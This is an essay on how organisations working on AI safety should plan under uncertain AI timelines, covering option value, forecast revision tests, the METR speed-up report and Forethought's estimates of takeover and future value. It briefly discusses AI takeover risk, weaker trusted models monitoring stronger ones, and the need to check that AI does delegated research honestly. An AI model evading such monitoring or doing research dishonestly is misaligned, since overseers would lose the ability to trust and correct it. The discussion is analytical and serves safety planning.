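Sometimes one plan is so much better than the others that the forecast hardly matters. In his Forethought essay, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. For example, if a slow project would do three times as much good as a quick one, but none if AI arrives first, it is the better choice as long as the chance of AI arriving first is below two thirds.

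### Why expected revisions widen the band

The calculation so far assumes that the forecast won't change again. If it probably will, waiting can be better even when switching looks worthwhile now.

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit worked out how far a price must move before a company should enter or leave a market. The company pays a fixed sum to enter and can't get it back, while the price of its product moves at random. Dixit showed that the company should wait for a price higher than the traditional threshold, which was running costs plus interest on the entry cost, because a price that has only just reached that threshold may fall again. A company already in the market should likewise accept some losses before leaving, since the price may recover and the company would then have to pay to get back in. The gap between the entry and exit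 prices was wide even when the fixed costs were small. Economists used the same idea to explain why foreign firms that entered the US market when the dollar was strong in the early 1980s stayed after it fell.

The same applies to the two programmes. Suppose the organisation is on the late programme and the forecast is 0.58. On that forecast alone, switching leaves the organisation 6.8 points better off after the cost. But suppose the forecast will move to either 0.48 or 0.68 over the next year, with equal chances. An organisation that switches now can expect 50.4 points. One that waits will switch if the forecast rises to 0.68, which gives it 58.4 points after the cost, and stay on the late programme if it falls to 0.48, which gives it 51.6. The average is 55, so waiting is better by 4.6 points.

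In this example, each edge of the band moves out by the size of the expected revision. If the forecast is likely to move by 0.1 in either direction, the band runs from 0.24 to 0.64, so the organisation in the table above shouldn't have switched even at 0.60. Bigger or more frequent revisions widen the band further.

That assumes nothing is lost by waiting, but for early-arrival work something usually is. If a year's delay doubles the cost of joining the early programme, from 16 to 32, then waiting gains nothing and the upper edge goes back to 0.54. Leaving the early programme is less urgent, because if AI comes late there is still time to leave (though projects whose growth compounds, such as founding a research field, lose from any delay). With these numbers, the band would run from 0.24 to 0.54. An organisation should be quicker to join early-arrival work than to abandon it, and how much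 quicker depends on how fast the chance to be useful is shrinking.

### Paying a little now to decide later

Any choice that leaves later choices open has option value if something useful may be learned in the meantime, and keeping a small programme running is one example. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Because you can develop the land later but can't undo the development, leaving it alone is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests if you expect to learn more. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that makes an irreversible investment gives up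 the chance to wait and see, and should count the value of that chance as part of the cost.

Option value sometimes favours spending a little now, because doing so keeps a later choice open. Suppose a training scheme for researchers costs 4 this year, to recruit teachers and design the course, and 16 next year to run. It is worth 30 if AI arrives late, which has a probability of 0.6, and nothing if AI arrives early. Committing to the whole scheme now costs 20 for an expected benefit of 18, an expected loss of 2.

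But the organisation can pay the 4 now and decide about the 16 a year later. If it will know by then whether AI is coming late, it will pay the 16 only when the scheme will work. It then gains 14 (30 minus 16) with probability 0.6, or 8.4 on average. Subtracting the initial 4 leaves an average gain of 4.4, so the scheme is worth buying in two stages even though it was not worth buying all at once.

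No one will have perfect information about AI in a year, so suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, whether AI arrives early or late. It will point to late arrival 54% of the time. When it does, the probability of late arrival rises from 0.6 to 0.78, and continuing is worth 23.3 − 16 = 7.3. Multiplying by the 54% chance of getting that signal gives about 4, which is what the first stage cost, so the gain is about zero.

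| How often the signal is right | Expected result of starting the scheme |
|---|---|
| 57% or less | −2 |
| 70% | About 0 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 4.4 |

A signal that is right 57% of the time or less has no option value, because the organisation would go ahead with the second stage whichever way the signal pointed.

### If the uncertainty doesn't clear

If Ord's objection to waiting is right, and the uncertainty about timelines won't clear in time, the organisation is in the top row of the table, and starting the scheme loses 2. It should not start, because the first stage buys only the chance to decide later, which is worthless if the organisation will know no more then than it does now.

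For a better scheme, Ord's objection supports committing now. If the training were worth 40 in a late-arrival world, committing now would gain 4 on average, and with nothing to learn, a pause between the stages would only lose a year. The objection therefore removes one reason to delay and leaves the decision to the plain expected values, without favouring caution or action in general.

As time passes, we do at least learn whether AI has arrived yet. Suppose the 0.4 probability of early arrival is spread evenly over five years, at 0.08 a year. After a quiet year, the probability of late arrival rises only from 0.60 to 0.65. Being able to cancel the second stage if AI arrives in the first year reduces the expected loss on the scheme from 2 to about 0.7, which is still worse than not starting.

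Ord's claim seems right about fully resolving the uncertainty, but too pessimistic if it means that nobody learns anything useful along the way. Several forecasters moved their dates by more than a year in November 2026 because of one report. But Kokotajlo and Erdil both knew of that report when they talked later that month, and Kokotajlo still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. A signal that is right 70% of the time would have to move someone from 60% to either 78% or 39%, and little evidence about AI moves people that far when they disagree about what it means.

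### Do forecasts move more than learning warrants?

A wider band makes sense if forecasts move because people are learning. But forecasts may also move because people overreact to news and then reverse themselves. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proposed a way to test which is happening without taking a view on the right forecast.

When someone gives a probability *p* to an event and revises it over time, the movement of the forecast is the sum of the squares of its changes. Its uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and zero when the forecaster is sure. For someone who updates rationally, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds without becoming any surer are probably overreacting, and people who become very sure with little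 movement are probably jumping to conclusions.

Their example uses two fair coins. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 1 or 0, for a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, the probability falls to 0, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which matches the initial uncertainty.

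The rule holds because a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If you know you'll raise your estimate next month, you should raise it now. In practice, the test measures whether forecasts tend to drift back towards one half, as they do when a forecaster keeps forgetting what they learned earlier.

Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their learning warranted, and people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half. Errors in recording the forecasts would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. In a large sports betting market, the excess was only about 5%, and it may have come partly from very small trades. So there is some reason to expect that individuals' AI forecasts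 will move too much, and that an average of many people's forecasts will perhaps do so less.

The test is weak when there is only one forecaster and one question. The forecast in the switching example, which went from 0.40 to 0.48 and back twice before rising to 0.60, has a total movement of 0.066. Its uncertainty was 0.24 at both the start and the end, so on balance the forecaster learned nothing. This is still only weak evidence that the forecaster is irrational. For a forecast that starts at one half, Augenblick and Rabin can show that a rational forecaster's movement would exceed about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time, and they think the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. Reaching even the lower figure would take about 200 moves between 0.40 and 0.48.

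This test is also much harder to apply to dates than to probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational forecaster unless you know how uncertain the forecaster was. A jump of two years is large for someone who was sure to within one year and small for someone whose range was 3 to 100 years, like Ord's. If forecasters also publish their spread, you can check whether they move too much, because their expected squared movement should equal the expected fall in variance. For example, a forecaster with a standard deviation of eight years has a variance of 64. Moving two years later and then two years earlier gives a total squared movement of 8, which is no cause for alarm. Medians are even harder to test, because they can shift without any new evidence, as Kokotajlo's would if AI had not arrived by January 2029.

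So Jurkovic's move from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 and back is not evidence of irrationality. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a forecaster was doing well either, because someone who starts from a poor estimate or ignores a piece of evidence altogether can still pass. The second problem matters here because Mowshowitz complains that the forecasters ignored what the AI companies had been telling them for months.

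The test would be useful only if AI forecasters published probabilities for many separate questions and updated them often. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 across all the forecasts before relying on the standard version of the test, which means dozens of questions that eventually resolve. Questions about when transformative AI will arrive can't provide that many, but questions about benchmark scores and company revenues could.

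### How far to move on the METR report

METR's November 2026 report is the best recent example for asking how far a forecast should move. For a planner, the answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the report's finding would be if AI were coming early than if it were coming late. Multiplying the prior odds of early arrival by this ratio gives the new odds.

An organisation that gave early arrival a probability of 0.40 needs a ratio of about 1.7 to reach the upper edge of the band at 0.54. One that started at 0.20, as Ord did for arrival within the next five years, needs about 4.6. So whether a report is a good reason to change plans can depend on the probability an organisation started with.

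The AI Futures Project treats the report as strong evidence. In November, Lifland and colleagues described a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI as five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They then projected progress forward in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (roughly, its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by July or September 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle gives late 2027, and extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their main model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

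Karthik Tadepalli, who writes about AI progress, first published an explainer that largely agreed with METR. On 22 November, he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were updating too quickly.

Tadepalli first argues that METR's report is evidence about how fast AI is speeding up AI research, not about whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People with long timelines often accept that AI is speeding up AI research but doubt that its abilities would soon extend to everything else, because they expect progress in other fields to depend on data that AI companies would have to collect slowly. For them, METR's finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for superintelligence. This seems right, and it means that the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is better supported than its 35% to 65% chance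 of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The argument doesn't help an organisation whose plans depend on the first forecast, such as an AI company deciding how far to trust automated researchers.

The second argument concerns computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause of the speed-up, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, it makes sense to give them more computing power to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli's follow-up six days later, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), estimates that accounting for experiments cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half, compared with METR's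 guess of about 80%.

Cotra's figure of four to nine times as much labour assumes that only labour increased. If computing power for experiments had grown in the same proportion, two to three times as much of each would be enough. AI would then be helping researchers much less than her estimate of ten times suggests, and the feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI would be weaker. A company can also raise its spending on experiments faster than usual for a year or two, but not indefinitely.

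The third argument is that the reported speed-up is too high to believe. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7-fold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, before giving up its AI models. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45, so making researchers seven times as fast multiplies progress by about 2.9. Cutting experimental computing power by 91% divides it by about the same amount.

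Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT 5.2. Under the same assumptions, this implies that the newest models make researchers about 1.3 times as fast but overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much.

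The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT 5.2 was already useful and the staff were comparing new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. It also comes from a different company. Still, people who find one task seven times quicker probably overstate the effect on all their work, and an emoji poll is poor evidence for such an important number.

Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models after most people, including Tadepalli, had dismissed it as a competitor. If the best internal AI were driving progress, the companies that had it should be widening their lead. This is weaker evidence, since DeepMind may still be behind on its unreleased models.

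There are good replies to Tadepalli. METR saw internal Anthropic data that Tadepalli did not. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, and those reasons may include figures on computing power for experiments. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this reply. The simplest of the AI Futures Project's projections also doesn't depend on what caused the speed-up. It requires only that the recent pace continue through 2027, which could happen with extra computing power alone.

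How much someone should update depends partly on how much of the evidence they had already taken into account. Mowshowitz thought much of the November movement was overdue and made only minor changes to his forecast. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the report gave him more reason to change his.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. That is a good reason to discount the small revisions that follow each new benchmark score. It would also be a reason to revise forecasts further in response to METR's report if the report is strong evidence, but Tadepalli disputes that, so the finding doesn't settle who is right.

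Doubts about measurement can substantially weaken evidence. Suppose that Anthropic's progress would have doubled by now in 50% of the worlds where AI comes early and 5% of those where it comes late. Seeing it double would have a likelihood ratio of 10, enough to raise Ord's 0.20 to 0.71. But if METR's methods would also show a doubling 15% of the time when there wasn't one, the ratio falls to about 3, and the same forecast rises only to 0.43, which is inside the band. An organisation that started at 0.40 would still reach 0.67 and should switch. These probabilities are invented, but METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so some allowance for measurement error seems necessary.

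Tadepalli also calls people's updates suspiciously asymmetric, but asymmetric updates aren't always a mistake. A forecaster at 0.40 might think there is a 10% chance of a report this dramatic and expect to move to 0.70 on reading one. A dull report should then move them down only to about 0.37. Forecasters should make a big jump on rare bad news and a series of small steps the other way on frequent reassuring news, and the mistake would be never to take the small steps.

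### What this meant for plans in November

For the two programmes, the leading forecasts fall on opposite sides of the band. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, and the chance within five years must be considerably higher, so anyone who accepts its forecast should probably choose the early programme. Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 favours the late programme, unless he thinks arrival is much more likely in the two or three years after that.

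An organisation that trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally would average the estimates Patel reported and get a 35% or somewhat higher chance of arrival before 2029. Over five years the chance might be 45%. That is inside the band, so the organisation should keep its current plan, or split its budget if its work can be split. But it would take only evidence about 1.4 times as likely under early arrival as under later arrival to push the chance past 54%, the band's upper edge.

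An organisation could also wait a few weeks before changing plans, which in November would have done little harm to most kinds of work. METR published on the 5th, the AI Futures Project published on the 10th, and Tadepalli replied on the 22nd and the 28th. An organisation that switched to the early programme on the 10th and back on the 28th would have lost 32 points to spend eighteen days on a different plan. Mowshowitz, who thinks some people overreacted, also warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing happens that year.

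## Does effort count for more if AI arrives early?

The worked example gave the two programmes similar payoffs, 100 for the early-arrival programme if AI came early and 90 for the late-arrival programme if it came late. Many people who work on AI safety would say the first number should be much higher, because they think an hour or a dollar does more good if transformative AI arrives soon. On this view, preparing for early arrival can make sense even if you think it unlikely.

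Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. To choose between two kinds of work, you multiply the probability of each arrival date by the leverage each kind would have then, add up the results for each, and compare the totals. Suppose the early programme were worth 300 if AI came early, and the other payoffs stayed the same. The break-even probability of early arrival would fall from 0.44 to about 0.19. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years would then just favour the early programme, leaving aside the cost of switching. Either the forecast or the leverage can settle the choice, but people pay far more attention to the forecast, as Oscar Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on*.

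### A model from 2015

Cotton-Barratt (2015) made an early version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that. Because nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. On that assumption, an extra year of work adds ten times as much to the chance of success on a problem that will get a tenth as much total effort.

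He asked colleagues for their guesses and used the medians. The median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive early as late, that present-day work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one, and that the later problem would end up with ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though AI was less likely to arrive early.

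That model leaves out the people whom today's work will attract later. His second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that effort grows exponentially, so adding 1% to the total now leaves it 1% higher permanently. The extra decades then no longer reduce the relative value of late-arrival work, and the comparison depends on how much effort each problem has already received. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much. Since 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, late-arrival work is about 1.5 times as valuable as early-arrival work in this model.

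Guesses about how much more work will be done in total on the problem if AI arrives late than if it arrives early ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much. At 1.4, even the first model favours working on late arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned slightly towards doing more for early arrival. People who argue for focusing on early arrival today use the same considerations, and add that early arrival is more dangerous.

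### Fewer people at work

If AI comes in 2027, the only people who will have worked on making it safe are those doing so now and a few who join later. If it comes in 2040, governments and universities will have had years to join in. Delaney adds that most people don't take a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously, so those who do have outsized influence.

But the few people working on it today could also do more later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, cites past growth of 10% to 25% a year in the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety. At that pace, the community's resources would grow between two and six times from 2027 to 2035. Delaney makes a similar point about individuals, many of whom are still junior. A student may gain influence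 faster than the field gets crowded, and so have more leverage if AI comes late, but a senior researcher at an AI company probably won't.

Forethought does accept one version of the premise. People who worry about AI safety are currently unusually close to the leading AI companies, and many work there. They would probably lose much of that influence if a government took over AI development or if China took the lead. This seems a stronger argument than the one about headcount, because growth in the field wouldn't make up for the lost influence.

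The headcount argument also weakens as more people accept it. After November's forecasts, many safety researchers will presumably aim at 2027. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that governments give far too little attention to early arrival, but that some of his friends and colleagues had become overconfident about it. Delaney would like someone to work out how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. Until someone does, it's hard to know which timelines people are neglecting.

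### A more predictable world

Someone planning for 2027 knows roughly which companies will build the most powerful AI, how they will train it, and who will be president of the United States, while someone planning for 2040 knows none of this. Ord called this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because a researcher could easily pick the wrong risk, the wrong approach, or a problem that others would have solved anyway.

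This objection applies much less to general-purpose resources. Money, political influence and trained people are useful however the details turn out, so Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on building them up and leaving most of the specialist research until afterwards. That decade is now over. When he wrote, the median forecast for roughly human-level AI was 2040 among experts and 2050 among the leading AI researchers.

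A predictable world may still be hard to influence. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety regulation has a reason to work towards a later arrival date, under a different government. Knowing who is in power helps a lobbyist little if officials refuse to meet, whereas an engineer testing safety methods on current models benefits a lot from knowing what the next models will look like.

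### Higher risk

If you think an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, much of the risk probably lies in futures where AI arrives unusually early. Delaney suggests that the median catastrophe might come at the 20th percentile of your timeline, the date by which you think AI has a 20% chance of arriving. In that case, anyone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should concentrate on early dates.

Forethought agrees that early arrival is probably riskier. If AI automates AI research soon, Forethought expects AI to improve faster afterwards than if this happens later. Most of the workable methods for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these methods work less well if each generation is far ahead of the last. But early arrival is more likely to involve models like today's, which may be unusually safe because they learn a good understanding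 of human values from human text.

More danger doesn't always mean more leverage, though. Suppose a piece of research improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 10%, whatever they were before. If the chance of avoiding it was 90%, it rises by 0.8 percentage points. If it was 50%, it rises by 2.4 points, and if it was 5%, by only 0.5. So someone who thinks the world has a 50% chance if AI comes early and a 90% chance if it comes late has about three times as much leverage in the early case. Someone gloomier, who puts the chances at 5% and 50%, has about five times as much in the late case. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a poker term for relying on the cards that could still win you the hand. Effort therefore counts for more in the early case for people who are moderately worried about it, but not for those who think it almost hopeless.

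### Late-arrival work can wait

Someone who prepares for early arrival can usually turn to late-arrival work afterwards, but not the other way round, which is why the inaction band in the worked example is lopsided. Delaney considers this a reason to start with early arrival, even for people who want to treat both possibilities equally. For example, a planner with a fixed-size team who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2031 or 2036 can give the two dates equal work only by spending the first five years entirely on 2031.

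Delaney makes an exception for community building and other work that has to be done in sequence and can't be rushed at the end. Recruitment may be the bigger exception. Ord thought in 2014 that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He was less sure about research that has to proceed in stages, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years. So delaying recruitment probably loses a lot of later work, more than delaying research does.

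The argument will also apply equally well next year. Someone whose forecast keeps moving later, as Kokotajlo's did in 2025, would have a new reason to postpone late-arrival work each time and might never start it. Anyone who relies on this premise should decide in advance when to stop waiting.

### What the future is worth without a takeover

The value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, so work aimed at an early AI arrival isn't necessarily more valuable even if it reduces that risk more. Forethought therefore separates two kinds of impact. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, for instance from preventing a coup by someone who controls powerful AI, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

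Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On their scale, 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable. They assumed that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best, and that four things have to go right to reach one:

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
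|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and reach good bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
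| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both put 2035 highest. Taylor's 0.27 for 2035 is 29% more than the 0.21 for 2027, so a person should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more if AI came then than if it came in 2035. On MacAskill's numbers, the threshold is 54%. To prefer 2045 to 2035, they would need to reduce the risk by 93% more on Taylor's numbers, or 58% more on MacAskill's. These thresholds leave out the probability of each date. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk about 2.6 times as much as in 2035 on Taylor's numbers, or 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's.

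The value falls after 2035 mainly because China would have more influence. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else if AI comes in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time. The risk of a coup in a dominant United States falls over the same dates, from 22% to 10% to 7%, because people would have more time to prepare.

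Taylor and MacAskill warn that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have put 2027 highest. They first expected later arrival to mean a better future, and changed their minds partly because they came to see more fully what China's chances implied. Their table supports the warning, since most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. If 2027 had the same figures as 2035 in those rows, the gap would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and about 6% for MacAskill. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the one on reflection. There also seems to be a small arithmetic error, since Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but correcting it doesn't change the order of the dates.

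People can ignore a gap of 29% or 54% if they think their work does three times as much good when AI comes early, but not if they think it does only slightly more.

For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045. The world is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, and improving the future achieves nothing if a takeover then wipes it out. Forethought can't tell whether people could improve the future more by then. They would understand the problem better, since researchers began studying threats such as AI-enabled coups in depth only in the last few years, but they would have less influence over whoever was building the AI. Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead by 2045, so this looks like its shakiest recommendation for anyone whose influence is mostly in the West.

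### Does early-arrival work carry over?

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay on broad timelines, agreed with many of its points but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Besides the arguments about neglect, risk and predictability, he argued that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If he is right, people who plan for early arrival lose little even if the forecast is wrong.

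The worked example already includes a little of this asymmetry, because the early programme is worth 20 if AI comes late, while the late programme is worth only 10 if AI comes early. Raising the 20 to 50 lowers the break-even probability from 0.44 to 0.31. Adding a threefold leverage advantage lowers it further, to 0.12.

Greenblatt's argument holds up well for a research team. If a group spends 2027 learning how to monitor AI agents and AI doesn't transform the world that year, the group will still have trained researchers, tools and working relationships with AI companies. Some of its results will go out of date if those companies change their methods, but the researchers will remain. Forethought also thinks a research community that forms to prepare for AI arriving early could move on to other problems.

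The argument fails for building an AI safety field in China, which takes years. Forethought expects China's attitude to AI safety to matter more the later AI comes. Researchers who spend those years at American companies may become very good at their jobs without creating any Chinese institutions. The argument also fails for outreach to school and university students, and for supporting candidates for state office who might one day reach national office. These projects are worth much less if AI comes in 2027, but if it comes in 2040, work aimed at an early arrival won't have replaced them.

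Work meant for a late AI arrival may also be more useful in an early one than Greenblatt thinks. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argues that people can hand unfinished research to AI systems once those are good enough to continue it. On this view, even a theory of decision-making that humans would need decades to finish is worth starting, since future AI could build on a half-developed version. A critic in the comments guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such research by a factor of ten, because the same people could be improving the safety of existing systems. Another pointed out that AI companies will control most of the computing power and may not use it on theories they don't respect.

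The idea is less speculative now than when the post appeared, because AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. But those problems came with clear criteria for a solution, and much safety research doesn't. The case is therefore strongest for theoretical work that humans have stated precisely. Someone would also have to check that the AI was doing the research honestly, and being able to check this is part of what the research is meant to achieve.

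Greenblatt found one counterargument appealing, that perhaps much more work should go to improving the future and that this work may have more leverage if AI comes late. He doubted both claims but was very uncertain. So part of his disagreement with Forethought is about how much this work matters, and better timeline forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

### Who should aim at which date

Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field, and can start reducing takeover risk immediately, should focus on the earlier dates. If AI comes early, people will be scarce because new projects won't have time to hire and train them. Fewer people are ready to contribute in time now than when Forethought published its note in January 2026. In the scenario where full automation arrives by the end of 2027, almost two years remained then and about one year remains now,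 so someone who needs six months to become useful would lose half the remaining time.

Whether to study first is a harder question. *Timelines to what?*, an essay from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, considers a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028, makes its holder 40% more effective through 2036, and makes no difference after that. It uses Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Through 2036, someone who starts work at once gets 60 points. Someone who studies first misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 times the other 45, which is 63, so studying first scores slightly higher.

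The essay then counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 as a third as valuable. Rescaled to total 100%, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The person who starts work now covers 87% of the total, and the student only about 60%. The multipliers are a crude adaptation of answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the author says they may be totally wrong. But the result holds with a much smaller multiplier. With Greenblatt's figures, starting work now beats the degree if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036.

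Delaney thinks the arguments for prioritising early arrival are somewhat stronger overall, and suggests that the safety community focus on roughly the 30th percentile of the timeline. That was about the start of 2029 in the forecast Kokotajlo made in early 2026, and is between 2031 and 2038 in Ord's. Delaney also thinks people who agree completely about the forecast should still specialise, with staff at AI companies and in key government jobs concentrating on very early arrival and school students on later dates.

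Ord grants that early-arrival work has special advantages, but in the July interview he didn't think everyone should stick to projects with quick results. The risk that AI arrives first may cut the value of a five-year project by a fifth or even half, but that matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He thinks people put too much weight on how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking silly kept people away from early-arrival work, since in most futures AI wouldn't come soon and the effort would seem wasted. Both could be right about their own time, because expecting AI too soon was the embarrassing mistake in 2015, while AI safety researchers in 2026 may be more embarrassed to expect it too late.

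For funders who want to reduce the risk of takeover, Forethought recommends aiming closer to 2035. It doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, whereas a later date leaves time to build organisations and train staff. If AI also improves more slowly after automating research, funders may have a long period in which they can hire human-level AI systems that are still under human control to do enormous amounts of safety research. This doesn't settle how fast to spend, and the argument about hiring AI later has become less clear-cut, because funders can already pay for AI that does hours of skilled work at a time. The more of a safety project these systems can do, the less a shortage of trained people limits what money can achieve in 2027.

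## When does hedging help, and when is it wasted?

The two programmes in the worked example were all-or-nothing, so each time the forecast moved, the organisation had to keep its plan or drop it. Most funders and governments can divide their money between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival. Those that already fund both have less reason to react to a new forecast. How much less depends mostly on how quickly each kind of work runs into diminishing returns.

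### Telling a hedge from a bet

An organisation that expects AI to arrive late but keeps a few people on emergency plans for 2027 is hedging, because their work will be useful if that expectation proves wrong. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes hedging against early AI as giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI came early.

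Diversification means spreading effort over things that could fail for unrelated reasons. A funder that supports five methods of controlling AI systems is diversified, since one may work even if another doesn't. But if all five need ten more years, the funder has no hedge against advanced AI arriving sooner, because none of them would be ready.

A bet on the less likely outcome commits all or nearly all of your resources to it. Someone who gives early arrival a 30% chance and spends the whole budget preparing for it will have little that is useful in the other 70% of cases. That can still be the best plan if the work does enough good in the 30%. The bet differs from a hedge in how much you would have left if the more likely outcome happened.

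Mission hedging is a stranger idea that applies to investments. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017) argued that some charitable foundations should invest more than an ordinary investor would in a company whose business they oppose. The usual advice is to invest nothing, on principle, or whatever maximises returns. A charity that fights lung cancer could buy tobacco shares, so that it has more money when more people smoke. As Roth Tran (2019) explains in the published version, this makes use of the risks specific to one company, which investors normally diversify away.

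### A budget of ten

Suppose an organisation has 10 units of money to spend. Spending *x* on early-arrival work yields 2√*x* if AI comes early, and spending the rest on late-arrival work yields √(10 − *x*) if it comes late. Each kind of work yields nothing in the other case. Because of the square roots, four times the money produces only twice the result. The factor of 2 means that early-arrival work, if AI comes early, yields twice as much as the same spending on late-arrival work would if AI comes late.

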